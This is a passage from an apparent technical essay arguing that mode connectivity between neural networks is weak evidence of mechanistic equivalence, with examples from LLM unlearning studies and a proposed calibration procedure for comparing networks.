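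Connectivity does not show that two networks compute the same way. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and outputs their sum. In network A, the first neuron computes relu(x₁) and the second is idle. In network B, the first is idle and the second computes relu(x₂). On the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are (1, 0) in A, (0, 1) in B, and (½, ½) at the midpoint between their weights. The midpoint activations are exactly the average of A's and B's for every possible input. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, the training loss is also flat along the path, even though A ignores x₂ and B ignores x₁.

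So a network can be a perfect blend of two others that have nothing in common, as in this example, where the activation vectors h_A and h_B are at right angles. Checking whether the two endpoint networks are similar requires comparing h_A with h_B directly.

### An argument from a flat line

Researchers have nevertheless used connectivity as evidence that two models are equivalent. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025), Pal, Wang and colleagues found that language models could unlearn a body of text about as well from a small part of it, called a coreset, as from the whole. In some cases a random 5% was enough. They cited mode connectivity between the coreset-unlearned and fully unlearned models as part of their evidence that the first is a faithful substitute for the second.

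The absence of a barrier is weak evidence by itself that the two models compute the same way. Both start from the same pretrained weights and go through the same kind of unlearning, so the loss would probably stay flat between them even if they had forgotten different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found no barrier between an original image classifier and the version unlearned with SCRUB. By the same reasoning, those two networks would be equivalent, although only one had unlearned anything.

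The SCRUB network later relapsed, so the flat line does seem to have indicated that the two networks were close in some respect. That is a much weaker claim than equivalence. Cheng and Amiri's result also shows that a smooth path doesn't establish equivalence, since privacy leakage still varied widely along theirs.

Pal, Wang and colleagues also compared how well the models withstood attempts to bypass the unlearning, which is more direct evidence of whether one can replace the other. Relearning tests would also help. Connectivity is useful here only with a comparison, such as the loss along the line between two models that unlearned different texts. If that loss were just as flat, the flat loss between the coreset model and the full one would not be evidence about the coreset.

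In their interpretability review, Barez and colleagues similarly write that, on Lubana and colleagues' interpretation, a barrier between two checkpoints "suggests" different mechanisms, while the absence of one "does not guarantee" that they are the same. The second claim is clearly right, but a barrier suggests a difference only if matched pairs under the same conditions usually have a lower one. Konda's transformers fail that condition, and the aligned vision transformers seem to meet it. Barez and colleagues also note that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists, which is another way weights can differ without a difference in mechanism.

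### A usable procedure

Most of these errors have a remedy, and together the remedies amount to a procedure for comparing two networks of the same architecture.

1. **Test the ends.** Choose the interventions and the size of difference that will count. Then measure both networks on the original data and on each counterfactual dataset.
2. **Align.** Use every known symmetry that preserves the network's function exactly. Check the method on a scrambled copy of one of the networks.
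3. **Interpolate.** Evaluate about 20 points on the line, and record the convexity gap and any improvement as well as the ordinary barrier. Repeat the measurement with rescaled activations.
4. **Use several datasets.** Measure both loss and accuracy along the line, on the original data and on the counterfactual datasets.
5. **Calibrate.** Do all of this for pairs that are known to match and pairs that are known to differ, and compare the new pair with both groups.

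The calibration pairs should resemble the pair in question in width, optimizer, amount of training and shared history. If the two networks are fine-tuned copies of one model, independently trained pairs are useless for comparison, because they would have barriers for reasons other than mechanism. Two networks should be called matched only if they have passed the same counterfactual tests, even if they had the same training procedure.

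Five networks trained on images with a cue and five trained on images without it give 20 pairs of the same kind and 25 mixed pairs. If the barriers in the two groups overlap almost completely, no threshold will separate the groups well, and the test is uninformative for that architecture. Each network appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the overlap will look more precisely measured than it is.

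### Is it worth the cost?

Testing the two endpoint networks takes much less compute than the rest of the procedure. It requires eight evaluations with the original data and three counterfactual datasets, and adding 19 intermediate networks requires another 76. Alignment can also take fairly little compute. Theus and colleagues trained their alignments for 5 passes through the data for vision transformers that had been trained for 150, and for a quarter of a pass for GPT-2 models that had been trained for 5. Training the calibration networks takes the most compute, which is manageable for small classifiers but prohibitive for large language models unless suitable checkpoints already exist.

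The ends also provide most of the answer. Mechanistic similarity is defined by the two networks' invariances, and one can measure those without looking at any network between them. The line can add something in only some of the possible outcomes:

| Ends on counterfactual data | Line on original data | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Barrier | Different mechanisms, as the ends already showed |
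| Different | No barrier | Different mechanisms that a barrier test alone would have missed |
| Same | No barrier | No difference found among the attributes tested |
| Same | Barrier above the range for matched pairs | Possibly an attribute that nobody tested, or a failure of alignment |

Testing the line between two models is worth the effort in the case described in the last row. The counterfactual datasets cover only the attributes that someone thought of, while a barrier on ordinary data can arise from a difference that nobody has identified. Finding a barrier is therefore a reason to look for such a difference. The search may find nothing, as the RoBERTa models suggest, since they had sizeable barriers but did not fall into groups.

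Measuring barriers along the line is also useful when there are many models to sort and no counterfactual data, as with Juneja and colleagues' BERT models. Sorting those models by the distance between their weights worked about as well, so it makes sense to try distance first, measure barriers where the grouping is still unclear, and then write counterfactual tests for a few models from each group.
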